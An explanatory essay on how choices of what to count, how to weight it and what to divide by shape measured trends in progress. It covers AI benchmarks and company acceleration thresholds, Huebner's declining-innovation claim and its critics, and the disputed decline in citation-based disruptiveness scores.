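# Choosing which capabilities count when measuring the pace of AI progress

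## What it means to measure a pace of progress

A technology's pace of progress is how much it improves in a given time. Improvement has no natural unit, so people usually measure it by counting inventions, patents, or tasks that a machine can do for the first time. These counts are often disputed. In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted important inventions per head and found a long decline, but critics answered that his choice of list could have produced it. The same difficulty now affects artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers measure progress mostly by testing models. Companies have also begun to write safety rules that depend on the measured pace.

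### Four choices behind every count

Measuring a pace of progress involves four choices, each of which can change the trend even when the technology is the same. The first is which achievements to count. The second is how much weight to give each one. Penicillin and the zip fastener could count as one invention each, or penicillin could count as a hundred. The third is what to divide the total by, such as years, people or money spent on research. The fourth is when to make the list, which could be before the achievements happen, as they happen or long afterwards.

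A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of achievements can affect the measured pace of progress. The example has twelve tasks in three groups of four. A machine first solves the tasks in group A in year 1 and those in group B in year 2, and it never solves those in group C. An analyst whose list has room for eight tasks can include any two of the groups.

| Groups on the list | Newly solved in year 1 | Newly solved in year 2 | Apparent trend |
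|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | Steady progress |
| B and C | 0 | 4 | Speed-up |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | Halt |

The machine is the same in every row. Group C adds no solved tasks to any total, but it matters because it takes up places that solved tasks would otherwise fill. People could arrive at each of these lists honestly. A test designer who starts work at the end of year 1 will pick B and C because the machine can already do the tasks in A. A historian who collects the machine's achievements at the end of year 2 will pick A and B. A teacher who wants some easy questions and some very hard ones could pick A and C.

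Counting all twelve tasks equally gives a total of four for each year, but weighting them can make the totals unequal. If each task in group B earns three points because it is harder, the yearly totals become 4 and 12. If the analyst instead gives three points to each task in group A, reasoning that the early steps made the rest possible, the totals become 12 and 4.

The divisor has a similar effect. Suppose research spending doubles between the two years, from $1 million to $2 million. The machine gained four tasks in each year, but it gained four per million dollars in year 1 and only two per million in year 2. Both figures are correct, but tasks per year measure how quickly the machine's abilities grow, while tasks per million dollars reflect how much each advance costs. An analyst would therefore be wrong to present the fall in tasks per dollar as a slowdown in the technology.

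### How a list can bend a trend

Selection bias is the distortion that results when the items on a list do not represent all the items that exist. The historian's list of A and B happens to give the right trend, but it still misleads because it makes the machine appear to solve every task, when it actually fails at a third of them.

The historian's error is called hindsight bias, which here means the distortion that arises when someone chooses the items already knowing how things turned out. (Psychologists use the term for a related habit, thinking after an event that one could have predicted it.) A list of achievements written at the end of year 2 leaves out group C, because nobody remembers the absence of an achievement as an event.

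Two further distortions depend on how long ago an achievement took place. Recognition lag is the delay before people judge an achievement important enough to list. Suppose that at the end of year 2, experts recognize the importance of all four tasks in group A but only one of the four in group B. The count falls from 4 to 1 even though progress was steady. Recency bias, the tendency to remember and list recent events more fully than old ones, pushes the trend in the opposite direction. If the experts recall all four tasks in group B but only two from group A, the count rises from 2 to 4.

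Recency bias and recognition lag may both affect a single list, in unknown proportions, and a trend may look plausible only because the two errors cancel out. One check is to draw up the list again some years later under the same rules. The count for year 2 will have grown if there was recognition lag and shrunk if there was recency bias. Fixing the list before year 1 prevents all three timing errors but not selection bias, since people who guess in advance which tasks will matter can still choose B and C.

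### Why "faster" needs more than a ranking

A good list of capabilities doesn't settle what the resulting numbers mean. The standard vocabulary comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing information.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals, where topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. A mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. The difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is far larger than that between topaz and corundum, though each pair is one point apart. Any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work as well.

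On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, each additional unit represents the same increase. Only conversions of the form *x′ = ax + b*, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserve this property. The zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, but the rise from 10 to 20 equals the rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, which is necessary for saying that one thing is twice another.

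"Faster" and "slower" compare one gain with another, and a gain is a distance between two numbers. Suppose the best AI model scores 10 in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the year after. On an interval scale that is steady progress. If the scale is only ordinal, an analyst may just as well square the scores, which gives 100, 400 and 900. The gains are now 300 and 500, a speed-up. Square roots give about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, with gains of 1.3 and 1.0, a slowdown. All three versions rank the models identically, and ordinal data offer no reason to prefer one of them. The changes that an interval scale permits do no such damage, because *b* disappears on subtraction and *a* on division:

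$$\frac{(ax_3+b)-(ax_2+b)}{(ax_2+b)-(ax_1+b)}=\frac{x_3-x_2}{x_2-x_1}$$

On an interval scale, "progress was twice as fast this year" can therefore be true even though "this model is twice as capable" is meaningless.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects in particular to software that uses the scheme to guide the choice of statistical method. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data are often useful. Neither point justifies relying on a speed-up that disappears when someone relabels the axis.

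A ranking can fail badly as a measure of speed because it depends on how often companies release models. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) imagines that every AI company but one has given up, and that the remaining company holds a model far better than anything on the market. If it releases that model on 1 January 2027 after six months of silence, the top of the ranking moves up one place in half a year, which looks like a slowdown. If it instead releases a hundred small upgrades over those six months, ending with the same model on the same day, the top of the ranking moves up a hundred places.

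Lewis holds that no current measure of AI ability is an interval scale. A person who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not 50% better. This is a strict standard, but some useful questions don't require a measure of ability. For example, we can record the date on which a machine first did a particular task, which is called a milestone, and calendar dates do form an interval scale. Counting milestones per year brings the problem back, because the count treats each milestone as an equal step.

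### Benchmarks, saturation and frontier models

Most numbers about AI progress come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix faults in real software, and its fixes are scored by running the software's own tests. A benchmark suite is a group of benchmarks reported together as a picture of ability.

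Scores on these tests have risen quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded gains in one year of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. The leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. At that stage a benchmark approaches saturation, when the best models score so close to its ceiling that the test can no longer distinguish between them. The ceiling is often a little below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes.

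When a benchmark saturates, progress can appear to slow even if models are still improving at the same pace. A series of scores such as 20, 60, 95 and 97 must flatten at the end because the scores are near the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a saturated test as useless for measurement, and says it is hard to replace because only scarce and expensive experts can write the hardest questions. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They respond by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number, called a composite index.

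Replacing an easy test with a harder one changes the set of tasks being measured, and the new scores need not have the same spacing as the old. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, a one-point gap between models on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, so the new test appeared to stretch the differences between models. When Costa converted the scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), the figure fell to 0.98 and the stretch disappeared. Six models are too few to settle which scale is better, since Costa calculated that a sample of that size would reliably reveal only distortions of about 25% or more. But a comparison of progress before and after the switch would depend on which scale the analyst used.

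Studies of pace usually follow only frontier models, those among the most capable at a given date. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it outscores everything its own company has previously released. They also offer an alternative definition, under which it must outscore every earlier model from any company. Under either rule, a line through the frontier can never fall, because models that set no record are excluded. A company's releases that set no record affect the data only by lengthening the gap before its next record.

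### What depends on the pace

Forecasters rely on measured pace most directly. They choose an indicator, estimate how fast it is changing and calculate when it will cross some threshold. Costa set out to make such a forecast but found too little public data to support it. Of the 62 AI systems in the sample, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a measurement from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. Of the 71 measurements, 52 came from METR's programme. Costa chose the systems for this purpose, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but the 52 METR results come from one set of tasks and one procedure, so they share any faults in that procedure. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* argues that once AI systems outperform people, comparing them with people will no longer distinguish one system from another,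 and forecasts will become more uncertain.

Some safety rules also depend on the pace of progress. The AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary code for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress in "aggregate capabilities" at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that the automation of research accounts for much of the doubling. The definition doesn't specify which capabilities count toward the aggregate or how much weight each gets.

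A footnote in the policy explains doubling with an example. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase, because two normal years multiply nine by nine. Anthropic is treating equal multiplications as equal amounts of progress. Without a choice of scale like this, "double" would have no definite meaning.

Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of five times the earlier trend over at least three months, and test it on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026.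 They estimate that Anthropic had gained about 44 points a year on its own composite index since its model of the previous November, against a baseline of about 16, a ratio of 2.7. Measuring from the February model instead raises the ratio to 3.3. Both ratios fall between two and five, so the choice of multiple determines whether the threshold was met, if we set aside how much of the gain automation caused.

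California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act increasingly require developers to have safety frameworks with thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislators to build on these requirements and proposes principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

In November 2026, the pace of progress became a practical question for Anthropic. AP (2026), citing a METR study, reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took the study to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this declaration on its overall rate of progress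 and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders have little way to decide between these dates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the withheld evidence was open to more than one reading.

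## Counts of important inventions

In the older dispute over inventions, Huebner (2005) reported in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and had since fallen steeply. He took his list of innovations from a published reference book and his patent figures from the US Patent Office, so critics could examine each of his choices. Adler (2005) covered the claim for *New Scientist* in *Entering a dark age of innovation* and collected responses from several well-known futurists.

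### Huebner's bell curve

Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), in which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans list 8,583 important events. He used the most recent 7,198, which cover the period since the Dark Ages, and fitted his curve to the years 1453 to 2003. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments in a year divided by world population.

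His argument depended on how that rate changed over time. He reasoned that if technology has no limit, each advance gives people more to build on, so the rate per person should grow exponentially. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, rising until technology is halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero. He meant an economic limit. A canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, is physically possible, but nobody could afford to dig it.

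A plain bell curve assumes a constant population. Huebner therefore used a modified one:

$$r = k_1P^{k_2}\exp\left\{-k_3\left[P^{k_2}(t-\mu)\right]^2\right\}$$

Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is the population in billions and *t* is the year. The constant *μ* is the year the bell curve would peak if the population never changed, and the other constants set its height, its width and its response to population growth. The best fit gave *k*₁ = 15.11, *k*₂ = 0.3078, *k*₃ = 0.00001732 and *μ* = 1832. Population growth makes the bell taller and narrower over time, which moves the peak from 1832 to 1873. In 2024 the curve falls below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting another Dark Age, because a much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people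 did.

To estimate the limit, he multiplied the rate by the population to get events per year, then summed this over all past and future years. By 2004 the running total had reached 85% of that sum, and he projected that it would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. If 7,198 events are about 85% of the total, only about 1,300 more of comparable importance will ever occur.

The 85% figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. A bell curve encloses a finite area, so an analyst who fits one will always find a limit. Huebner's two alternatives also leave out a third possibility. If the world produced 30 important inventions every year forever while its population grew, the rate per person would fall, but technology would never slow down or reach a limit.

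Huebner checked his result against patent counts, which are exact and don't depend on historians' judgment. He divided the number of patents granted to US residents each year by the US population. Using only US data also avoided a weakness of the world figures, which include large, fast-growing populations in poor countries that contribute few inventions to the list. Patents per person peaked in 1916, 43 years after the main series, then declined overall, with an upswing in the 1990s.

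That upswing continued. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports that patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back to 75% of their peak in 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, added the latest figures and found that they had reached 95% of the peak. This recovery makes the series poor evidence for a bell curve. It is not clear evidence of a revival in invention either, because patent law changed a good deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out.

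### What happens without the divisor

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. The rate per person fell because the population grew proportionally more. The table applies his formula to approximate world populations to show how much population growth affects the rate.

| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
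|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |

The fitted number of events per year peaks around 1980, more than a century after the rate per person, and is still higher in 2004 than it was in 1873. The same list and curve therefore give a long decline when events are counted per person, but a long rise followed by a recent dip when they are counted per year.

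The essay *Scientific stagnation* bases a calculation on world population, which grew by a factor of about 3.75 between 1900 and 2000. If the number of scientists grew at the same rate and each was only half as productive in 2000, they would still produce nearly 1.9 times as much as their predecessors.

Huebner wanted to know how hard it is for an average person to develop something new, and dividing by population makes sense for that purpose. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, says that innovators are declining as a percentage of the world's population. As with tasks per dollar in the earlier example, a fall in such a ratio does not mean that the technology is slowing down.

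Huebner also considered dividing by gross domestic product (GDP) per head instead of population. GDP per head grew 9.62-fold in the twentieth century while population grew 3.77-fold, so the rate would have fallen by a further factor of 2.55. He concluded that his published decline was conservative, but this is true only in comparison with divisors that grew faster than population. A slower-growing divisor would have given a gentler decline, and the number of events per year, without dividing by population, rose for most of the twentieth century.

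### Critics and replies

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technology advances exponentially, told Adler that the events on the list were arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". Huebner had already addressed this objection in his paper with an analogy. If economists had no prices, only a historical list of important products, choosing the products would be subjective, but the number of products per head would still be a useful, if cruder, guide to prosperity as long as the same criteria applied throughout.

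A consistent count can still show the right trend if chroniclers miss half the important events of every decade, although its total will be too low. The trend will be wrong if they miss a tenth of one decade's events and most of another's. Bunch and Hellemans could have made this error even if they applied the same standard in good faith to the 1890s and the 1990s, because they could have known far more about which inventions would turn out to matter from the 1890s than from the 1990s.

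Huebner himself gave a reason to doubt that the list's standard was constant. The list contains 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He thought that the first mission demonstrated new technology but that the later ones could be called marginal improvements. Removing such entries would make the decline steeper, so he again described his result as conservative. Yet if the list includes repeat shuttle flights, its bar may well be lower for recent decades, which is recency bias. The 37 entries alone make little difference, since they amount to 1.6 a year, or about 4% of the yearly number on the fitted curve. The paper gives no comparable count of minor improvements from the nineteenth century, so the net effect of removing all minor improvements is unknown.

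Smart accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed a growing share of innovation. A modern car depends on a great deal of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture, and people no longer see each improvement in that computation as an invention. Bailey gives a related example: a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both automobiles, but the technology inside them is very different. Huebner replied that it didn't matter whether people or machines did the innovating. He said that an innovation the chroniclers of technology fail to notice is probably minor.

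This reply equates importance with visibility. It is reasonable for a single small change to a car factory's software, which no one would expect a history of technology to include, but much weaker for a thousand such changes that together halve the cost of a car. A list of separate events leaves out improvement that arrives in small steps, so if more progress now takes that form, the count will fall for that reason alone. Smart gave no measurement of how large this shift had been, so his objection remains plausible but unproven.

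Theodore Modis, a physicist who also works with lists of historical milestones, agreed with Huebner that exponential growth cannot last but expected no collapse. He thought the rate of change was at its peak, with as much change ahead as behind, and would fall as slowly as it had risen. That would put technology at 50% of its eventual total, compared with Huebner's estimate of 85%. Both analysts believe in a limit, and the gap between their figures shows how little the historical record constrains estimates of where it is.

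### How recognition and memory can make a peak

A list can show a peak even if nothing about innovation has changed. Imagine that important inventions appear at a constant rate, and that two processes determine which of them a chronicler includes. Because of recognition lag, only a share 1 − e^(−a/30) of the inventions of age *a* years has gained recognition. People also forget, so only a share e^(−a/200) is still remembered. If the two processes are independent, the proportion that reaches the list is

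$$L(a)=\left(1-e^{-a/30}\right)e^{-a/200}$$

Recognition dominates for young inventions and forgetting for old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the age at which the two balance:

$$a^*=30\ln\left(1+\frac{200}{30}\right)\approx 61\text{ years}$$

For a list drawn up in 2003, like the one Huebner used, the proportions are as follows.

| Year of invention | Age in 2003 | Share on the list |
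|---|---|---|
| 1803 | 200 | 37% |
| 1873 | 130 | 52% |
| 1903 | 100 | 58% |
| 1942 | 61 | 64% |
| 1973 | 30 | 54% |
| 1993 | 10 | 27% |

A reader of this list would conclude that the rate of innovation peaked during the Second World War and had fallen by more than half by the 1990s, although the true rate never changed. The constants 30 and 200 are invented, and the example shows that such an artefact is possible but does not prove that Huebner's peak is one.

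The simplest version, in which the true rate per person is constant, fits his results badly. Its listed rate per person peaks in 1942, almost seventy years too late. Moving the peak back to 1873 while keeping the recognition constant at 30 years would require a memory constant of more than 2,000 years, which means hardly any forgetting. The fit improves if the number of inventions per year is constant instead. Dividing by the growing population then gives a listed rate that stays roughly level from 1750 to about 1900 and falls to around 40% of its 1900 value by 1973. In this version, population growth causes most of the fall, and late recognition deepens it at the end.

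Compiling the list again later would test this explanation, since an artificial peak should move forward with the date of the list. The best available evidence concerns music and film. Karnofsky's *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"* quotes Matt Clancy, who reviews research on the economics of innovation, on *Rolling Stone* magazine's lists of the 500 best songs. The typical song in the 2021 list was released about seven years later than the typical song in the 2004 list, whereas a peak that depended entirely on the date of the list would have moved by 17 years. Clancy also looked at a ranking of films that critics revise each decade, and the average release year of its top ten stayed around 1945. The judges' standpoint therefore affected the song ranking but had no visible effect on the film ranking.

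Late recognition also makes Huebner's forecasts hard to check. His curve falls below three events per billion people in 2024. But with the constants above, people would so far have recognised only about 6% of that year's important inventions, so a chronicle written today would seem to confirm the forecast whether or not it was true.

### Murray's list and the 1950 cut-off

Charles Murray tried to avoid the problem of recent work by leaving it out. His book *Human Accomplishment* (2003) covers the sciences, technology, philosophy and the arts from 800 BCE to 1950. For it, he built inventories of notable people and achievements and rated the people from 1 to 100 by how much space reference works gave them. In *Does America Still Have What It Takes?* (2014), he calls 1950 his "cut-off date for assessing lasting influence". In reading notes, the blogger nomagicpill connects the cut-off to "epochcentric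 bias", the psychologist Dean Simonton's term for a form of recency bias.

The cut-off should reduce recognition lag as well. In the worked example, 83% of the inventions of 1950 have gained recognition by 2003, and the listed count rises almost all the way to the cut-off. A decline that starts well before 1950 would be harder to dismiss as an artefact of the lag. According to *Scientific stagnation*, Murray found such a decline, with science most productive, relative to population, in the late 1800s. But the cut-off doesn't remove the lag entirely. The essay says he used reference works written after 1950, and anyone writing an encyclopaedia in the 1960s had only two or three decades in which to judge the science of the 1940s.

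Holden Karnofsky's *Where's Today's Beethoven?* reanalyzes the same data and gives a less gloomy picture. The number of acclaimed figures in Europe and the United States rose between 1400 and 1950, in both science and the arts. Adjusted for those countries' populations, the counts still showed no clear stagnation, and the number of scientific figures per person appeared to increase. This needn't contradict a peak in the late 1800s, since a series can rise over five centuries and still reach its highest point before the end.

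The trend differed by country, so historians of different countries could draw opposite conclusions from the same book. Cold Takes' *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"* lists significant figures per million people, with the arts and sciences combined. Britain's rate fell from 2.48 in the second half of the eighteenth century to 1.02 in the first half of the twentieth, while Switzerland's rose from 1.43 to 2.71.

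A decline appeared only when Karnofsky divided by "effective population", an estimate of how many people had enough education, health and opportunity to do important work. Karnofsky judged its growth rate in each period from trends in literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university degrees, usually choosing a rate close to that of the fastest-growing indicator. Because output per head had been roughly constant, any allowance for better education or health produces a decline, however it is calculated.

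Karnofsky prefers the explanation that ideas get harder to find, because early workers in a field take the easy discoveries and later ones need more effort for each advance. He also argues that Murray's scores measure acclaim, not excellence as Murray believed. Acclaim can be checked in sports, where there is other evidence that standards have risen. Karnofsky plotted well-known rankings of the greatest baseball and basketball players by the middle year of each career, and found that they favoured the past far more than he thought credible.

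In a later update, Karnofsky gives more weight to such bias and to the limited attention of critics. One reader imagined that a few centuries ago 100 serious books came out each year, and intellectuals read and discussed 50 of them. Today 10,000 might come out and only 500 find an audience, no matter how many of the others are just as good. A list based on such discussions will lag behind the supply of good work. Karnofsky accepts this as a partial explanation but doubts that it is the whole one. A much larger pool of talent should produce a few works that are better than everything earlier, and critics would notice those even if they missed the rest. But in his data even the most acclaimed works tend to come from the past.

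### Whether agreement between lists is confirmation

Agreement among several lists seems to reduce the worry that any one of them is arbitrary. Huebner's series has a correlation of 0.865 with Murray's numbers and 0.853 with an index that a researcher named Gary built in 1993 from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. A correlation of 1 would mean that two series rise and fall in perfect proportion. The Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, takes these figures from Woodley (2012), *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence*, and calls Huebner's result "quite robust". Woodley was trying to link innovation to changes in inherited intelligence, but the comparison of the lists doesn't depend on that link.

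The third index in the comparison adds almost no new evidence. Like Huebner's, it counts events listed by Bunch and Hellemans, but it divides them by the population of developed countries only. Its agreement with Huebner's index shows that the result holds when the divisor changes. The comparison cannot reveal errors in the list, because both indices include the same errors.

Dividing two lists of counts by the same population figures can also make the lists agree when the original counts did not. In this hypothetical example, two chroniclers count events at four dates.

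| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| List A, events | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| List B, events | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| List A, events per billion | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| List B, events per billion | 10 | 6 | 3.3 | 3 |

The correlation between the two lists of events is exactly zero, but the correlation between the two rates per billion people is 0.99, because dividing by population makes both series mostly reflect population growth. Gary's index and Huebner's are both rates per head, so this could affect the published correlations, though it is unclear how much. Comparing the counts before dividing by population would be a fairer test.

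Even undivided counts from different books would not be fully independent. Historians read one another, use the same encyclopaedias and live at about the same time, so they agree on which old inventions mattered and are similarly uncertain about new ones. High correlations show that a chronicler's choices are not idiosyncratic, which answers part of Kurzweil's complaint, but all chroniclers could still be making the same error.

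A more informative comparison would use a list with different sources and a different way of choosing entries, such as the one in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to search English Wikipedia for articles about technological innovations and record when and where each innovation first worked. After removing duplicates and ideas that never worked, they had 54,079 innovations, more than seven times as many as Huebner used. They stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully.

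Their results show an enormous increase in innovations per head of world population over the very long run, and do not reproduce a worldwide decline since 1873. In the twentieth century, innovation kept rising in the United States, by then the largest source, while it stagnated in Britain and declined in Germany and France after the Second World War.

The Wikipedia list has weaknesses too. Its volunteer editors may write more readily about technology from their own lifetimes, which would tilt the trend upwards. Buera and colleagues found a strong relationship between their counts and patent applications from 1970 to 1999, but their check compares countries. It shows that the list identifies inventive places, but gives little evidence about whether the list treats the 1890s and the 1990s alike. Still, two large lists disagree about the direction of the trend, which makes it hard to treat Huebner's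 decline as a robust fact about technology.

### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, who developed some of the founding ideas of nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities instead of counting events. He told Adler that a "more direct and detailed way" to quantify the history of technology was to measure capabilities such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation. He said that some of these had followed exponential trends and others had not.

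Measured capabilities avoid several faults of lists. The cost of a calculation in 1980 doesn't depend on whether historians remember it. Many small improvements also show up in the figure even if nobody notices each one, which answers Smart's objection. The units are meaningful too. If one computer does a calculation for half the price of another, that ratio is the same whoever compiles the data.

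Research on measured output supports a weaker version of Huebner's claim. Karnofsky draws on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper that compares measures of output with the number of researchers. Growth in US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain, has been roughly constant since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has soared. The paper finds similar patterns in farming, life expectancy and the density of computer chips. Each further percentage gain thus seems to take more researchers than it used to, but the pace of improvement has not declined.

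The size of that decline depends on how one measures a gain. *Scientific stagnation* quotes an estimate by the economist Benjamin Jones that US productivity rose about sixfold during the twentieth century, at a steady 1.8% a year, while the number of workers producing knowledge rose about nineteenfold. Because the growth rate was steady, the absolute yearly gain was about six times as large at the end of the century as in 1900, so the average knowledge worker contributed 6/19, or about 32%, as much. Measured as a percentage, the yearly gain did not change, so the average contribution fell to 1/19, or about 5%, of its 1900 level.

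Drexler's approach also leaves open which capabilities to track. Even with perfect measurements, an analyst will report exponential growth if they track the cost of computation and stagnation if they track a capability that has levelled off. Bits per second, kilometres per hour and dollars per calculation have no common unit, so combining them into a measure of technology as a whole requires weights, and Drexler did not suggest any in his remarks to Adler.

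## Citation and patent measures of novelty

Citation databases seem to remove the need for a chronicler. Scientists list the earlier papers they relied on, and patents list earlier patents, so an analyst can judge millions of works by what later authors cited. Huebner's patent series needed no chronicler either, but it gave every patent equal weight. Citations can help distinguish a patent that changed its field from one that made a small improvement.

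The best-known study of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2023, reported a steep decline in papers and patents that break with earlier work. Its critics attribute most of the decline to references missing from the data.

### How the CD index works

The study used the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The letters stand for "consolidating" and "disruptive". We would expect later authors to cite a paper without the work it built on if it made that work obsolete, and to cite both if it strengthened that work.

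To score a paper P, an analyst collects the papers from the next five years that cite P, or any work on P's reference list, and sorts them into three groups. Some cite P but none of its references (*n*_I), some cite P together with at least one of its references (*n*_J), and some cite the references but not P (*n*_K). The score is

$$CD=\frac{n_I-n_J}{n_I+n_J+n_K}$$

The CD index runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive). James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

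Suppose a paper, P, cites an old work, A, and a newer one, B. Ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Two cite only P, three cite P and A, one cites P and B, three cite only A, and one cites only B. The table shows P's score with a complete reference list and with references missing from the database.

| References recorded for P | P alone | P with a reference | References only | CD index |
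|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 |
| B only | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If P has no recorded references, no later paper can cite both P and one of its references. Every citation of P then counts as disruptive, so a single citation gives P the maximum score.

### The reported decline

Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, calculated the index for 25 million papers in Web of Science and 3.5 million US patents. They repeated the analysis on another 20 million papers from four other sources. The version published in *Nature* covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to the University of Minnesota. The average score fell in every field. The table gives the smallest and largest percentage falls for papers and for patents.

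| Field | Period | Average at start | Average at end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The declines were steepest in the early years. The number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant, although far more papers and patents appeared each year. As with Huebner's inventions per person, the falling average didn't mean fewer breakthroughs.

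Park and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond citations. The ratio of different words to total words in paper titles fell by at least 76.5% in every field, which they took as a sign of fewer new ideas. That ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words repeat, so the growth of publishing may explain part of the drop. They also found that verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "use". The decline in disruptiveness persisted among Nobel-winning papers and in leading journals.

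### Records without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, began with a plotting error. The software had silently dropped the largest values from the study's histograms, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, though the calculations still included them.

These works made up about 4% of the papers and 5% of the patents, but they had a large effect because most other scores were close to zero. The average paper in Web of Science scores about 0.040. If 4.3% of papers score 1, they contribute 0.043 to that average, so the remaining papers must average about zero.

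In SciSciNet, an open database that Holst and colleagues used as an alternative, 97% of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. The figure for patents was 78%. The researchers checked the original documents of random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

Such errors create a trend if they become rarer. Let *s* be the share of records that wrongly score 1 and *m* the average of the rest. The measured average is then

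$$\bar{c}=(1-s)m+s$$

Suppose *m* is always 0.02, but *s* falls from 30% to 2% as record-keeping improves. The measured average falls from 0.31 to 0.04 even though the science hasn't changed. If *s* stayed at 10%, the average would be too high every year but wouldn't decline. Adding more records doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't change *s*. The false decline comes from a selection bias that changes over time. This kind of bias can affect any average over a changing collection, including a suite of AI benchmarks that gains and loses tests.

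Park and colleagues had adjusted for the number of references in a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. But they assumed a straight-line relationship between the number of references and the score, which cannot capture the jump in the score at zero references. When Holst and colleagues added a separate term for works with no references, the estimated fall in the score shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers in SciSciNet and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents.

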